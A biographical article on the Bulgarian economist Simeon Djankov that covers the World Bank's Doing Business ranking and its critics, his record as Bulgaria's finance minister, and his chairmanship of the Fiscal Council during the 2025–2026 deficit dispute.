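# Simeon Djankov: World Bank economist, founder of Doing Business and Bulgarian finance minister

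## Education, early World Bank career and the founding of Doing Business

Simeon Djankov (born 1970, also spelled Dyankov) is a Bulgarian economist who founded Doing Business, the World Bank's yearly report that scored and ranked countries on how easy their rules made it to run a firm. He was Bulgaria's finance minister from 2009 to 2013. Since March 2025 he has chaired Bulgaria's Fiscal Council, an independent body that assesses the government's budgets and forecasts.

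Djankov became known for Doing Business. The project rested on a claim he has defended for more than two decades, that heavy regulation of business does harm and that economists can measure how heavy it is. Many governments acted on this claim. Academic critics disputed both parts of it, and reviewers appointed by the World Bank later came to share many of their doubts.

### Education and first posts

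Djankov earned a BA in economics at Geneva College in Pennsylvania in 1993, then an MA (1995) and a PhD (1997) at the University of Michigan. His thesis, "Three Essays on the Economics of Transition", was about the move from central planning to markets. His main adviser was Alan Deardorff, a trade economist.

Short biographies disagree about some of his posts. The World Bank's *Doing Business Founders* says he joined the World Bank Group in 1997 and chaired the board of the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development in 2013–2014. His *Curriculum Vitae* dates his first work for the Bank to 1995 and the chairmanship to 2012–2013. The dates here come from the CV, which is much more complete.

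He started as a consultant on Europe and Central Asia in June 1995, while still a doctoral student. In August 1997 he became a Young Professional, a junior recruit, at the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that invests in and advises private firms. He worked as an economist on East Asia from May 1998 and as a senior financial economist on Europe and Central Asia from April 1999. His papers from these years are largely about firms coming out of state control, and cover restructuring in Slovakia and Romania, management turnover in Czech enterprises, and market discipline in Bulgaria. He also studied who owns and who controls East Asian companies with Stijn Claessens.

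In March 2001 he became a principal author of the World Development Report 2002, the Bank's flagship annual study. He managed Doing Business at the IFC from February 2002 to January 2008, then served as chief economist for finance and private sector development until July 2009, when he left for the finance ministry in Sofia.

### From a background paper to a yearly report

The World Development Report 2002 was subtitled *Building Institutions for Markets*. Joseph Stiglitz, then the Bank's chief economist, had chosen institutions as the theme, and Djankov was to write the chapters on institutions and firms. In *The Doing Business project* (2016), a short memoir quoted at length on the economics blog Conversable Economist, Djankov recalled asking the economist Andrei Shleifer to help with background papers. Shleifer agreed on the condition that they use the work to gather new datasets covering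 many countries.

Djankov (2022) wrote in *Doing Business 2.0* that two older influences shaped what they chose to measure. One was the experience of centrally planned economies, where he and others had documented how overregulation wasted entrepreneurial talent. The other was Hernando de Soto's book *The Other Path*, which showed that the cost of setting up a legal business in Peru was high enough to shut out the poor.

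*The Regulation of Entry* (Djankov, La Porta and colleagues, 2002) is the best known of the resulting papers and the clearest guide to the method. It examines what it took to open a firm legally in each of 85 countries in 1999. To make the answers comparable, Djankov and his colleagues described one imaginary firm, a domestically owned limited liability company in each country's largest city. The firm rents its premises, employs 5 to 50 people, does no foreign trade and has start-up capital of ten times GDP per person, or the legal minimum where that is higher.

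The authors counted the procedures, business days and official fees for this firm. A procedure is any required dealing with an outside party, so a Bulgarian founder who obtained a certificate from the registry in Sofia and then paid the fee at a designated bank had completed two. The authors counted days on the assumption that officials never stall and the founder knows all the rules from the start, and they left bribes out of the fees. Most figures came from official sources, and the authors also commissioned at least one independent report from a local law firm in every country.

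| Country | Procedures | Business days | Fees (US$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mozambique | 19 | 149 | 256 |
| Italy | 16 | 62 | 3,946 |
| Canada | 2 | 2 | 280 |

Mozambique's fee was the lowest of the three in dollars, but it exceeded the country's annual GDP per person, while Italy's was a fifth of its GDP per person. Across the whole sample, a founder faced on average about 10 procedures, 47 business days and fees equal to 47% of GDP per person.

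One explanation for these requirements, which goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou, is that screening new firms protects the public from bad products and pollution. If so, countries that screen more strictly should have better goods and cleaner water. Another explanation, which Shleifer and others had called the tollbooth view, is that officials require permits so that they can charge for granting them. Under this view, countries with more procedures should have more corruption.

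The data fitted the tollbooth view better. Djankov and colleagues found that stricter entry rules were associated with sharply higher corruption and a larger unofficial (off-the-books) economy. They found no sign that stricter rules were associated with higher quality, less pollution, better health outcomes or stronger competition.

None of this proves that procedures cause corruption. Long procedures may give officials a chance to demand bribes, but corrupt officials may also invent procedures for that purpose, in which case abolishing a few forms would not remove the corruption. A third condition, such as weak courts, may also produce both. The authors raised a version of this themselves, suggesting that a well-meaning government without good courts or a free press might have to rely on permits, with corruption as an unwanted side effect. They then looked at which governments regulate most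 and found that those with fewer political rights and weaker limits on the executive had heavier rules, even after allowing for income. That makes the benevolent explanation harder to defend, but it is still a correlation, and freer countries differ from unfree ones in many other ways. Djankov wrote in 2022 that the direction of causation between poverty and heavy regulation is unclear.

Most of the research behind Doing Business has the same gap. In 2021 a panel of six academics reviewed the method at the World Bank's request. In *Doing Business: External Panel Review* (Alfaro, Auerbach and colleagues, 2021), they examined the papers that the project cited for nine of its indicators and found that nearly all compared countries at a single point in time. Only one tested whether outcomes changed when the rules changed. A few papers used statistical methods to try to isolate cause, but two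 of these, on labour law and on courts, relied on the same variable, the historical origin of a country's legal system. Using it for both is shaky because legal origin could then affect jobs through the courts as well as through labour law.

Studies of actual reforms suggest more modest effects. Alfaro and colleagues cite a review by the World Bank economists Miriam Bruhn and David McKenzie of a decade of efforts to make registration easier for very small firms. The review found that most of these efforts produced a small rise in the number of formal firms, if any. *The demise of Doing Business*, an article on the economics policy site VoxEU, gives a more favourable account of the research on single countries, describing it as broadly consistent with the project's philosophy, with China and India as partial exceptions.

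### How the ranking worked

The first Doing Business report came out in 2003 with five sets of indicators for 133 economies: starting a business, employing workers, enforcing contracts, getting credit and resolving insolvency. By 2020 the ranking drew on ten sets for 190 economies. The World Bank had added construction permits, electricity connections, property transfers, minority investors, taxes and cross-border trade. It left employing workers out of the ranking, though staff still collected data on it. The 2020 edition was the last before the World Bank ended the series in 2021 over altered data.

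The approach of 2002 survived the expansion. Staff sent questionnaires to more than 15,000 local lawyers, accountants, architects, officials and other specialists, and asked what the rules would require of a hypothetical firm. They then turned each raw figure into a score from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × (worst − country) / (worst − best)

"Worst" and "best" are the benchmarks at the two ends of the scale, usually the poorest and best results on record. Suppose, with invented figures, that a firm spends 700 hours a year preparing, filing and paying its taxes in the worst case and 50 in the best. A country where this takes 375 hours scores 100 × (700 − 375) / (700 − 50), or 50. If online filing then cuts the time to 245 hours, the score rises to 70.

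Tax time is one of four equally weighted components of the Paying Taxes indicator, so a 20-point gain in tax time raises the indicator by 5 points. Paying Taxes is one of ten equally weighted indicators, so the overall Doing Business score rises by half a point.

A reform that added half a point to a country's score raised its rank only if other countries were less than half a point ahead. Scores in the middle of the table were tightly bunched, so a small gain could move a country up many places. If twelve countries were within half a point, for example, it would pass all of them. A country could also improve its score and still lose places because those around it had improved more.

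Small disturbances in the data could move a country's ranking as much as small reforms could. Alfaro and colleagues report that, across the indicators combined, about 14% of the entries for individual economies came from only one or two respondents. No research supported the equal weights, either. A single component of the contracts indicator covered both whether a court can seize a defendant's movable assets before trial and whether a woman's testimony counts for as much as a man's, and it is hard to think of a principle for weighing one against the other. Changes of method could also move countries in the rankings. In 2018 Paul Romer, then the Bank's chief economist, complained publicly that such changes had shifted the rankings in ways that misled readers.

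### The case for the project

Before Doing Business, researchers studying institutions in poor countries relied mostly on commercial risk surveys that scored broad concepts such as the rule of law or political stability, according to an earlier VoxEU article. A list of 19 procedures, each with an office, a fee and a number of days, is more useful to a finance minister than a low score for the rule of law, because anyone in the country can check the list and the government can remove items from it. Conversable Economist, whose author edits the journal that published Djankov's memoir, makes the related point that a reader who disputed a Doing Business score could usually trace the disagreement to a particular assumption.

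Timothy Besley, an economist at the London School of Economics, sat on an independent panel that reviewed Doing Business in 2013 and recommended large changes, but he has also praised the project. The World Bank's promotional page *What leaders are saying about Doing Business* quotes him as saying that "there is no other comparable project in terms of scale or scope." In *Law, regulation, and the business climate*, Besley (2015) described it as a major resource for academics, journalists and policymakers, with close to ten million visits to its website a year.

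Governments responded to Doing Business. In a later survey also titled *The Regulation of Entry*, Djankov counted 193 reforms of business entry in 116 countries between 2003 and 2008. He put the total for all the areas measured at nearly three thousand in the decade to 2020. These totals are imperfect evidence of the project's influence, since its own staff decided what counted as a reform and governments would have made some of the changes anyway. The targets politicians set themselves are better evidence. Narendra Modi aimed for 50th place when he became prime minister of India, according to a University of Leeds briefing paper that is otherwise critical of the index. The British government committed itself to a place in the top five, and the European Commission cited the poor rankings of some member states in arguing for a single European capital market, as McCormack, another critic, notes.

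So the project changed what governments did. Most of the criticism starts with the question of whether this made firms and workers better off.

### Rules on paper and deals in practice

The World Bank also runs Enterprise Surveys, which ask managers of real firms how long procedures took them. In *How Business is Done and the 'Doing Business' Indicators*, Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett (2010) compared the survey answers with the Doing Business figures in more than 100 countries for getting an operating permit, getting a construction permit and importing goods. Favoured firms reported short waits almost regardless of what the law required. The waits of less favoured firms varied widely but were still not significantly related to the Doing Business figures. They also found that, in countries surveyed more than once, a fall in the official number of days was as likely to accompany longer reported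 waits as shorter ones.

Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett (2015) returned to the comparison five years later in *How Business Is Done in the Developing World* and concluded that the legal times do not summarise firms' experience "even modestly well". They argue that strict rules in a weak state leave room for deals, and that how long a firm waits depends on the deal it can strike.

In their 2002 paper, Djankov and his co-authors set out to describe official regulation and did not claim to measure what founders experienced in practice. They reported that a founder in Georgia could complete 13 procedures in 69 business days for $375, or pay a legal advisory firm $610 and finish in three days, and they used the first set of figures. Alfaro and colleagues grant that both kinds of measure can be accurate and still differ. One could go further and argue that deals are to be expected under the tollbooth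 view.

This is a sound defence of the data as a description of law, but a jump of twenty places in the ranking doesn't prove that local firms now wait less. The yearly list of top reformers encouraged ministers to think it did. Djankov partly conceded the point in 2022, when he proposed using administrative records to check that most businesses use the online services for which a country gets credit.

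### Gaming the rank

Once rankings became a political goal, some governments looked for easy ways to improve theirs. Alfaro and colleagues describe countries that adjusted minor technicalities known to affect their ranking, and others that rejected sound advice from the Bank's own experts because it would have lowered their score. Djankov himself mentions an allegation that Azerbaijan "trained" respondents in how to answer the questionnaire.

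Besley's panel recommended in 2013 that the Bank drop the overall ranking and keep the separate indicators. Management refused, arguing that the ranking drew attention and led to more detailed conversations about policy, and that if the Bank stopped ranking countries, somebody else would do it with the Bank's data. The 2021 panel repeated the recommendation in stronger terms. It accepted that outsiders might well build their own tables, and thought this an improvement because neither the Bank nor its client governments would give those tables the same weight.

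Justin Sandefur, a member of the 2021 panel, was not neutral. He had already criticised the index in print, and a Center for Global Development (2019) post describes an "extended assault" by Djankov at a public debate after the moderator had read out some of that criticism. But the panel's case against the ranking does not depend on him, because Besley's panel had made the same case eight years earlier and anyone can inspect the bunched scores and arbitrary weights.

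Management was right about at least one thing. Without a league table, press coverage and political interest would surely have dropped, and so would some of the pressure to reform. But the league table also created the pressure to cheat.

### The "employing workers" dispute

Some of what Doing Business measured is simply waste, such as a third visit to the same registry. Labour law is different, because a rule that costs the employer money may be worth a lot to the employee. The employing workers indicator, which covered minimum wages and protection against dismissal, measured the cost to employers and scored countries higher when it was low.

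Aid groups and other critics objected that the Bank was rewarding governments for weak labour protection. The Catholic charity CAFOD argued that the indicator encouraged countries to cut safeguards although nobody had proved a link between such cuts and jobs or growth. In response, a commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cited a 2004 study of labour regulation in 85 countries by Juan Botero, Djankov, Shleifer and others. In that study, heavier regulation was associated with lower workforce participation and higher unemployment. The study is relevant evidence, but it comes from the people who designed the indicator and is open to the same doubts about cross-country comparison as the work on entry.

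In 2010 the Bank removed the indicator from the ranking. Two years earlier, internal evaluators had found that it ignored the offsetting benefits of job protection and followed the letter of international labour conventions but not their spirit. They also criticised Doing Business as a whole for measuring the burdens of regulation but not its benefits. The Bank later partly addressed this criticism, for example by adding a measure of building safety controls to the construction permits indicator.

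Djankov still wants the employing workers indicator restored. His 2022 paper cites research that estimates that rules which apply once a firm reaches 50 workers are equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour. It also cites a Swedish reform that let firms with fewer than 11 employees exempt two workers from the rules on who must be laid off first. Productivity in those firms then grew 2–3% more than in larger ones. He adds that strict laws lead employers to hire informally, which leaves workers with no protection.

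Only that last argument addresses the critics' own concern, the welfare of workers. The productivity figures show that protection has economic drawbacks, which few of the critics denied, but they don't measure what protection is worth to the people who have it. Alfaro and colleagues took a position between the two camps. They advised the Bank to restore and improve the indicator, because labour costs matter to firms and labour law matters to workers, but to stop ranking countries on the result.

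## Finance minister of Bulgaria and chairman of its Fiscal Council

Djankov was Bulgaria's finance minister from July 2009 to March 2013. He was also deputy prime minister under Boyko Borisov, but never joined Borisov's centre-right party, GERB. The finance post let him apply his preference for a light state to a national budget. Both as minister and as chairman of the Fiscal Council since 2025, he has held that a small, poor country with a fixed exchange rate should keep its deficit and debt low, keep its taxes flat and preserve its ability to join the euro.

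Much of this argument depends on the exchange rate. From 1997 until Bulgaria adopted the euro in January 2026, a currency board tied the lev to the German mark and then to the euro, and the central bank had to hold foreign reserves against every lev it issued. The bank could not devalue in a recession or print money for the government when no one else would lend to it. The government therefore had to rely on low debt and savings as its safety margin.

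### Cutting the deficit

Djankov took office in a deep recession, with tax revenue falling. He froze public-sector pay and most pensions and cut ministries' running costs. Cuts at the Bulgarian Academy of Sciences brought researchers out in protest. From 2012 the government also raised the retirement age by four months a year. Eurostat's figures as they stood in spring 2013, just after he left, were these:

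| Year | Deficit (% of GDP) | Public debt (% of GDP) | Economic growth (%) | Unemployment (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 4.3 | 14.6 | −5.5 | 6.8 |
| 2010 | 3.1 | 16.2 | 0.4 | 10.3 |
| 2011 | 2.0 | 16.3 | 1.8 | 11.3 |
| 2012 | 0.8 | 18.5 | 0.8 | 12.3 |

Later revisions moved some of these numbers and made the 2009 recession look shallower, but the deficit still fell every year.

Some accounts of his term put the 2012 deficit at 0.45% of GDP, which is the finance ministry's cash figure and counts spending when the money is paid out. Eurostat counts spending when the state takes on the obligation, so its deficit figure includes the cost of a road that a contractor has built but the government has not yet paid for.

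In early 2010 Djankov made his first attempt to take Bulgaria towards the euro, preparing to apply for ERM II, the exchange-rate arrangement that a country must join before adopting the currency. In April the government disclosed unpaid bills from contracts that its predecessor had signed without budgeting for them. It raised its estimate of the 2009 deficit from 1.9% to 3.7% of GDP and dropped the application as a result. The Greek debt crisis, which had also begun with a revision of official figures, had in any case made other governments wary of new candidates. In July 2010 EU finance ministers opened an excessive deficit procedure against Bulgaria, the EU's process for making a member state correct a deficit above 3% of GDP. They closed it in June 2012.

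According to biographical accounts, a second attempt in 2013 failed because of the crisis in Portugal. It cannot have got far, because Djankov had told the *Wall Street Journal* in September 2012 that he saw only costs in joining the euro at that point, and he was out of office six months later. Bulgaria entered ERM II in July 2020.

### Flat taxes and budget limits

Djankov inherited Bulgaria's flat taxes, although he is often associated with them. A coalition led by the Socialists introduced a 10% corporate tax in 2007 and a 10% personal income tax in 2008. It also set the tax on dividends at 5%, where it stayed throughout his term, although some accounts credit him with a 10% rate. Djankov kept these rates through a recession, when a finance minister short of revenue might have raised them. He also extended the 10% rate to interest on bank deposits from January 2013.

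Supporters of a single low tax rate usually argue that it is simple to collect and gives people less reason to hide income, which matters in a country with a large unofficial economy. Critics object to how it divides the tax burden between rich and poor. Bulgaria's income tax had no general tax-free allowance, so a cleaner on the minimum wage paid the same 10% rate as a bank director, and both paid 20% VAT on most of what they bought.

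In 2011 parliament wrote Djankov's fiscal rules into the budget law. He had wanted them in the constitution, along with a two-thirds majority requirement for tax increases. The law capped the deficit at 2% of GDP and government spending at 40%. Some summaries incorrectly describe the 40% ceiling as a limit on debt, which Bulgaria's fiscal rules set at 60%.

### Did austerity pay?

The first argument for Djankov's record is that Bulgaria did not need an emergency loan from the EU and the International Monetary Fund during the crisis, even though Greek banks owned a large part of its banking system. Hungary, Latvia and Romania all did. In December 2009 the rating agency Standard & Poor's raised its outlook for Bulgaria from negative to stable, the only such improvement in the EU that year. Moody's raised the country's credit rating in July 2011, when it was downgrading much of southern Europe.

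Djankov deserves only part of the credit for Bulgaria's low government debt. His predecessors had run surpluses and left him one of the lowest debts in the EU, and according to Eurostat it rose by about four percentage points of GDP between 2009 and 2012. He still kept it low, which was harder in those years than during the earlier boom.

Critics point to the table's figures for unemployment, which almost doubled, and growth, which never reached 2%. Eurostat's measure of the share of Bulgarians at risk of poverty or social exclusion rose from about 46% in 2009 to 49% in 2012, the highest in the EU. Most pensions were frozen from mid-2009 until April 2013, while prices rose by roughly a tenth. Average wages rose by about a fifth before inflation between 2009 and 2012, but partly because low-paid workers lost their jobs and dropped out of the average.

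It is hard to say how much of this the cuts caused. A building boom paid for with foreign money had collapsed before Djankov arrived, and Bulgaria's main export markets were stagnating. The better criticism is that he could have borrowed more. If the government had borrowed an extra 1% of GDP in each of four years for pensions and hospitals, debt would have reached around 22% or 23% of GDP, still very low for the EU. Caution was reasonable in 2009 and 2010, when nobody knew which country lenders would abandon next, but the case for it was weaker by 2012. Bulgaria sold €950 million of five-year bonds that July, yet pensions stayed frozen for another nine months.

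Djankov's memoir *Inside the Euro Crisis* (2014) describes the crisis as he saw it from the meetings of EU finance ministers. He represented a country outside the euro, which makes him a useful witness to how the larger states handled Greece. He is less useful on Bulgaria's own budget, since he was defending decisions he had made a year or two before.

### Leaving office in February 2013

Accounts of Djankov's departure differ. According to one, he resigned in protest at Borisov's decision to advance subsidies to farmers. News agencies at the time reported it in the context of nationwide protests over winter electricity bills. He resigned on 18 February, the day after tens of thousands of people marched.

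Both accounts can be true. Djankov opposed giving the farmers more money, and with an election due that summer, Borisov had good reason to part with the minister the public most associated with austerity. But the quarrel over subsidies alone does not explain the timing. Two days later, on 20 February, Borisov announced the whole government's resignation as the protests grew violent. Djankov stayed on as finance minister until a caretaker cabinet took over in mid-March, then spent the next twelve years mostly in academic and World Bank posts abroad.

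### A watchdog nominated by GERB

On 27 March 2025 parliament elected Djankov chairman of the Fiscal Council for six years, by 118 votes to 17 with 12 abstentions. GERB-UDF, the alliance of Borisov's party GERB and the smaller Union of Democratic Forces, had nominated him, and GERB was again leading the government. Parties in the governing coalition had also nominated the other four members. Two of them, including the financial expert Lyubomir Datsov, were GERB-UDF nominees. A candidate from outside the cabinet parties did not get enough votes.

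The parties whose budgets the Council was to assess had chosen all five of its members, and its chairman, Djankov, was a former minister from the largest of those parties, GERB. If this had made the Council partial, it would probably have been lenient toward Temenuzhka Petkova, GERB's finance minister in 2025.

The Fiscal Council had doubts about one of the government's main budget plans, the use of an EU escape clause that lets a country raise defence spending without triggering a deficit procedure, the state news agency BTA reported in *Fiscal Council Expresses Reservations about Defence Spending Increase in Bulgaria*. Later in 2025 the Council judged the revenue forecasts in Petkova's draft budget for 2026 too high and warned that fast-growing debt could end Bulgaria's reputation as a low-risk borrower, according to BTA's *Fiscal Council*. When the National Assembly first officially invited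 the Council that year, the ruling party stayed away, Fakti.bg reported.

The Council was just as critical of the 2025 result. BNT's *Structural Reforms Needed or Risk of Higher Taxes and Debt* summarises its argument that, with the economy growing well, the deficit should have been no more than 0.8% of GDP. Economic.bg's *“Fiscal innovations”* reports its finding that the government had kept the cash deficit down largely by failing to carry out about 3.8 billion leva (€1.9 billion) of planned spending. An underspend of that size makes one year's result look better but does not make the next year's budget any easier.

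All this is good evidence that Djankov does not protect GERB, but it is less clear that he is neutral about policy. In May 2026 the Council urged the next government to keep the flat tax, scrap automatic increases in public wages and pensions, and align social security contributions for all workers, according to BNR's *Bulgaria's Fiscal Council calls for tighter spending in 2026 budget* (2026). People of any politics can judge whether a forecast is too optimistic, but voters should decide whether rich and poor pay the same rate of tax. A party that wants progressive taxation could fairly object that the Council, which is supposed to be impartial, has sided with the policy Djankov supported as minister.

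### The dispute over the 2025 deficit

In April 2026 the National Statistical Institute's *Notification tables for debt and deficit for 'General Government' sector* put Bulgaria's 2025 deficit at €4.1 billion, or 3.5% of GDP. According to Economic.bg's *Eurostat has confirmed*, the EU's escape clause for defence allowed the country to exclude military spending of up to 1.5% of GDP from the calculation. Without the spending that qualified, the deficit was 2.9% of GDP, just under the EU's 3% limit.

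By then GERB had lost power. Rumen Radev, whose Progressive Bulgaria formed a government in May, accused the previous cabinet of having "lied" about public finances to join the euro, as Agence Europe's *Imminent opening of excessive deficit procedure against Bulgaria* reports. Petkova replied that the statistical institute and Eurostat had agreed the figures, which left no room for manipulation, according to BTA's *PM Warns Bulgaria Faces EU Sanctions under Excessive Deficit Procedure*.

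Djankov's estimate was closer to Radev's. On 16 June he told Bulgarian National Television that the total deficit for 2025 was about 5.5% of GDP, according to Markov's *Chairman of the Fiscal Council proposes 3 reforms to fill the budget* (2026). Europe Sun's *Bulgaria's Deficit Could Reach 5.5-6% of GDP* reported that he added it might approach 6%, and that he spoke of €2.2 billion to €3.4 billion. That range is more likely the amount he thought the official figure had missed. It cannot be the whole deficit, because 5.5% of Bulgaria's GDP is about €6.4 billion.

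Two days later Datsov contradicted him, saying in Investor.bg's *Любомир Дацов* that there had been no manipulation in the 2025 budget and that Brussels was opening a deficit procedure because Bulgaria lacked a vision for the years ahead. GERB-UDF had nominated both men, so party loyalty does not explain the disagreement.

Datsov was right about the reason for the procedure. In July 2026 EU finance ministers found that Bulgaria had an excessive deficit. The Council of the EU's *Council Decision on the existence of an excessive deficit in Bulgaria* (2026) accepts that higher defence spending fully explained the excess over 3% of GDP in 2025. The finding was based on the European Commission's forecast of a 4.1% deficit for 2026, which was more than defence spending could explain.

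But that decision relied on the April figures. On 17 September, in Mediapool's *Дянков*, Djankov said that Radev was right and that Bulgaria should apologise to Brussels for the incorrect 2025 deficit figure. On 21 October Eurostat raised the figure to 4% of GDP. The finance ministry blamed unrecorded spending at the state road agency, according to Дума's *Евростат отчете бюджетен дефицит от 4% от БВП на България* (2026). If the allowance for defence is unchanged, the part of the deficit that counts against the 3% limit is now about 3.4%, and the excuse that finance ministers accepted in July no longer applies.

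Djankov was therefore right that the official number was too low, and Petkova's appeal to Eurostat's approval is now much weaker. His own estimate of 5.5% has held up far less well, since the revision added half a point of GDP, a quarter of the gap between the original official figure and his. Further revisions may follow, because Eurostat has stated reservations about the Bulgarian data, as Mediapool's *Евростат* (2026) reports. The statistical institute may also correct the figure again after studying reports from the national Audit Office, according to Investor.bg's *НСИ ревизира нагоре бюджетния дефицит за 2025 г. до 4% от БВП*.

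The revision also doesn't settle whether anyone hid the spending on purpose. Bills can go unrecorded because of deceit or bad bookkeeping, and the ministry now blaming its predecessors has an interest in the first explanation. Petkova has questioned both the audit of the road agency and the information Bulgaria sent to Eurostat, according to Fakti.bg's *Евростат отчете дефицит от 4% от БВП на България*. In 2010, Djankov's own government announced its predecessor's unbudgeted contracts, and that experience may have made him quicker than Datsov to suspect a hidden deficit.

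### The deficit procedure and the 2027 budget

In the June interview, Djankov said the excessive deficit procedure was not so scary, since Belgium and France were in the same position, and recalled that under him Bulgaria had left its earlier procedure in a year and a half. That procedure formally lasted almost two years, though the deficit was under 3% by the end of 2011. The new timetable is longer. EU finance ministers told Bulgaria to limit growth in net government spending to 4.2% in 2026 and to between 3.2% and 3.4% in each of the following three years, which should bring the deficit below 3% by 2029, according to BTA's *EU Council Confirms Excessive Deficit Procedure for Bulgaria*.

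The remedies Djankov proposed, which Markov lists, were consistent with his approach as minister. He wanted to close the state-owned Bulgarian Development Bank and return its €2.27 billion of capital to the budget. He also wanted pensioners to leave the state administration, and civil servants, police and soldiers to start paying their own social security contributions, which he expected to raise €620 million. The bank's capital is the largest sum, but the budget would receive it only once. EU accounting rules also generally treat capital that a government takes back from a company it owns as a financial transaction, which reduces borrowing but not the deficit. The social security change would raise money every year, but it would amount to a pay cut unless salaries rose to match.

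Djankov supported Radev over the 2025 figures, but the Council also criticised the new government's budget plans, which suggests that Djankov had not simply taken its side. The draft budget for 2026 planned a deficit of 5.7% of GDP, and the Council objected that it relied on spending adjustments and debt with no strategy for structural reform, as Fakti.bg's *Фискалният съвет за Бюджет 2026* reports.

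The Council was harsher about the 2027 budget. In November it found "no real consolidation" in the draft, with revenue overstated and spending understated (Gotsova, 2026, *„Няма реална консолидация“: Фискалният съвет с остри критики към Бюджет 2027*). Two weeks later it estimated that the government needed further lasting measures worth 1.1% to 1.4% of GDP in 2027, or €1.5 billion to €2 billion, to bring that year's deficit close to 3%. Without new measures, it expected the deficit to climb back to 4.8% in 2028, when a temporary tax on windfall profits runs out (Дума, 2026, *Фискалният съвет призовава за допълнителни мерки за намаляване на дефицита*).

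The same government has nonetheless proposed to strengthen the Council. A bill that passed its first reading in November would require the Council to approve the finance ministry's spring and autumn economic forecasts, and the cabinet to give written reasons whenever it rejected the Council's opinions, according to Дума's *Фискалният съвет вече ще одобрява двете годишни макроикономически оценки на МФ* (2026). The opinions would still not be binding. The bill would also abolish Bulgaria's own automatic mechanisms for correcting a breach of the fiscal rules, on the ground that they could conflict with the EU's. Djankov would gain more influence as chairman, but Bulgaria would rely less on the kind of domestic rule he once wanted to put in the constitution.

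## Academic posts and the World Development Report 2019 on technology and work

Between his posts at the finance ministry and the Fiscal Council, Djankov taught, ran a graduate school in Moscow and returned to the World Bank. At the Bank, he and the economist Federica Saliola directed the World Development Report 2019, *The Changing Nature of Work*, which is the fullest statement of his views on automation. It argues that fears of mass job losses are on balance unfounded, and that governments should spend more on children's health and schooling and on protecting workers without formal jobs.

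### Posts after 2013

Djankov became a senior fellow at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, a Washington think tank, in April 2013. He was also adjunct faculty at Harvard's Kennedy School from August 2013 to June 2014. In October 2013 he took over as rector of the New Economic School, a private graduate school in Moscow. An earlier rector, Sergei Guriev, had emigrated that spring after investigators repeatedly questioned him about a report he co-wrote on the jailed oil magnate Mikhail Khodorkovsky, according to The Moscow Times' *New Economic School Appoints Guriev Replacement* (2013).

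The dates here again follow Djankov's CV as of May 2021. According to the CV, he was at both Peterson and the Moscow school until 2016, although some biographies say he stopped being rector in 2015. The CV also says he became policy director of the Financial Markets Group, a research centre at the London School of Economics (LSE), in April 2020. But a 2019 conference biography, Les Rencontres Économiques' *Simeon Djankov*, lists him as a former executive director of the group, so he must have had an earlier post there that is missing from the CV.

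According to his CV, Djankov's second spell at the World Bank began in January 2018, though he was involved with Doing Business again from 2017. He became a senior director in the Bank's research department in 2019 and left in March 2020. The next month he rejoined Peterson and took up the LSE post, and he held both positions when he compiled the CV. His subjects since then have included bankruptcy during the Covid pandemic, Russia's economy under sanctions and the financing of Ukraine's reconstruction. One finding was that bankruptcies in advanced economies fell during the pandemic, because government support saved firms that would otherwise have failed.

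### Why he expected no mass unemployment

In a 2018 article that shares the report's title, Djankov and Saliola describe the future of work as a contest between automation and innovation. A machine that takes over a routine task removes jobs, but cheaper production can increase sales, and making and selling new products requires workers. Employment does not fall if new tasks appear at least as fast as machines take over old ones.

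The April 2018 working draft of the World Bank's *World Development Report 2019* (2018) cites an American estimate that one more robot per thousand workers lowers the share of people in work by 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points. It also notes that Foxconn, the electronics assembler, cut its workforce by about 30% as it brought in robots. By contrast, the article cites an estimate that technology replacing routine work created more than 23 million jobs across Europe between 1999 and 2016.

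The overview of the final version of the World Bank's *World Development Report 2019* (2019) relies heavily on figures for industrial employment. Industry's share of all jobs fell by 10% or more in Portugal, Singapore and Spain after 1991, but rose from 9% to 25% in Vietnam and from 3% to 10% in Laos.

These figures show that factory work did not disappear, but they are weak evidence about automation. Much of the change came from firms moving production to cheaper countries, which would have happened with or without robots. A new factory in Vietnam also does not help a worker laid off in Spain. In an interview with Khosla (2018), Djankov said the report's most troubling finding was that manufacturing jobs were staying in East Asia instead of moving to Africa, South Asia or Latin America, where the young populations are.

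In the same interview, Djankov argued more generally that much higher unemployment would require firms to adopt technology much faster than in the past. He said his team had found no such acceleration and no large gains in productivity, and that the world was creating 30 to 40 million jobs a year. The finding on adoption appears to conflict with the foreword to his own report, in which the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, wrote that the pace of innovation "continues to accelerate", but both can be true if inventions were arriving faster and firms were no quicker to use them. Djankov's conclusion still depends on the speed of adoption, which can change.

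Anner, Pons-Vignon and Rani (2019), in *For a Future of Work with Dignity*, object that past waves of automation may not predict the next one. They point out that published estimates of the share of jobs at high risk of automation ranged from 9% on average across rich countries to 47% in the United States. They worry more about the quality of the new jobs than their number. A clerk who loses a permanent post and finds work through an app still counts as employed, but may lack sick pay and predictable hours.

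Djankov also applied his argument about pace to inequality, reasoning that if technology was not spreading faster than before, it could not be widening income gaps much faster either. The overview reports that inequality, measured by the Gini coefficient, fell or did not change in 37 of 41 emerging economies between 2007 and 2015. The four exceptions included Bulgaria, where Djankov was finance minister for almost half of that period.

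The team's position on inequality hardened during 2018. The April draft called concerns about growing inequality "underestimated", whereas the final overview treats rising inequality as mostly a perception, spread by social media, that the data do not support. Anner and his colleagues show that the conclusion depends heavily on the data chosen. The overview says the richest tenth of Russians saw their share of income fall from 52% to 46% between 2008 and 2015, but 2008 was the peak. Measured from 2005, the fall is one percentage point. In India, which the overview omits from its examples, the same share rose from 45.5% to 56.1% between 2005 and 2015. Household surveys, the usual source for Gini figures, also tend to miss the very rich. The critics have the stronger case, at least for large countries such as India.

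### Skills, protection and the taxes to pay for them

If machines take over routine tasks, workers need other skills. The overview names advanced cognitive skills such as solving complex problems, social skills such as teamwork, and the ability to adapt. Since 2001, the share of employment in jobs that depend heavily on non-routine cognitive and social skills had grown from 33% to 41% in advanced economies and from 19% to 23% in emerging ones.

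Djankov and Saliola's team wanted governments to start with early nutrition, health care and preschool, because later skills build on what children learn before the age of five. Retraining adults has a worse record. According to the draft, only 30% of 90 rigorously evaluated youth employment programmes raised employment or earnings, and the gains were small.

Education does not guarantee a job, however, because firms must also want to hire the people a government trains. According to the overview, university graduates made up almost 30% of the unemployed in the Middle East and North Africa.

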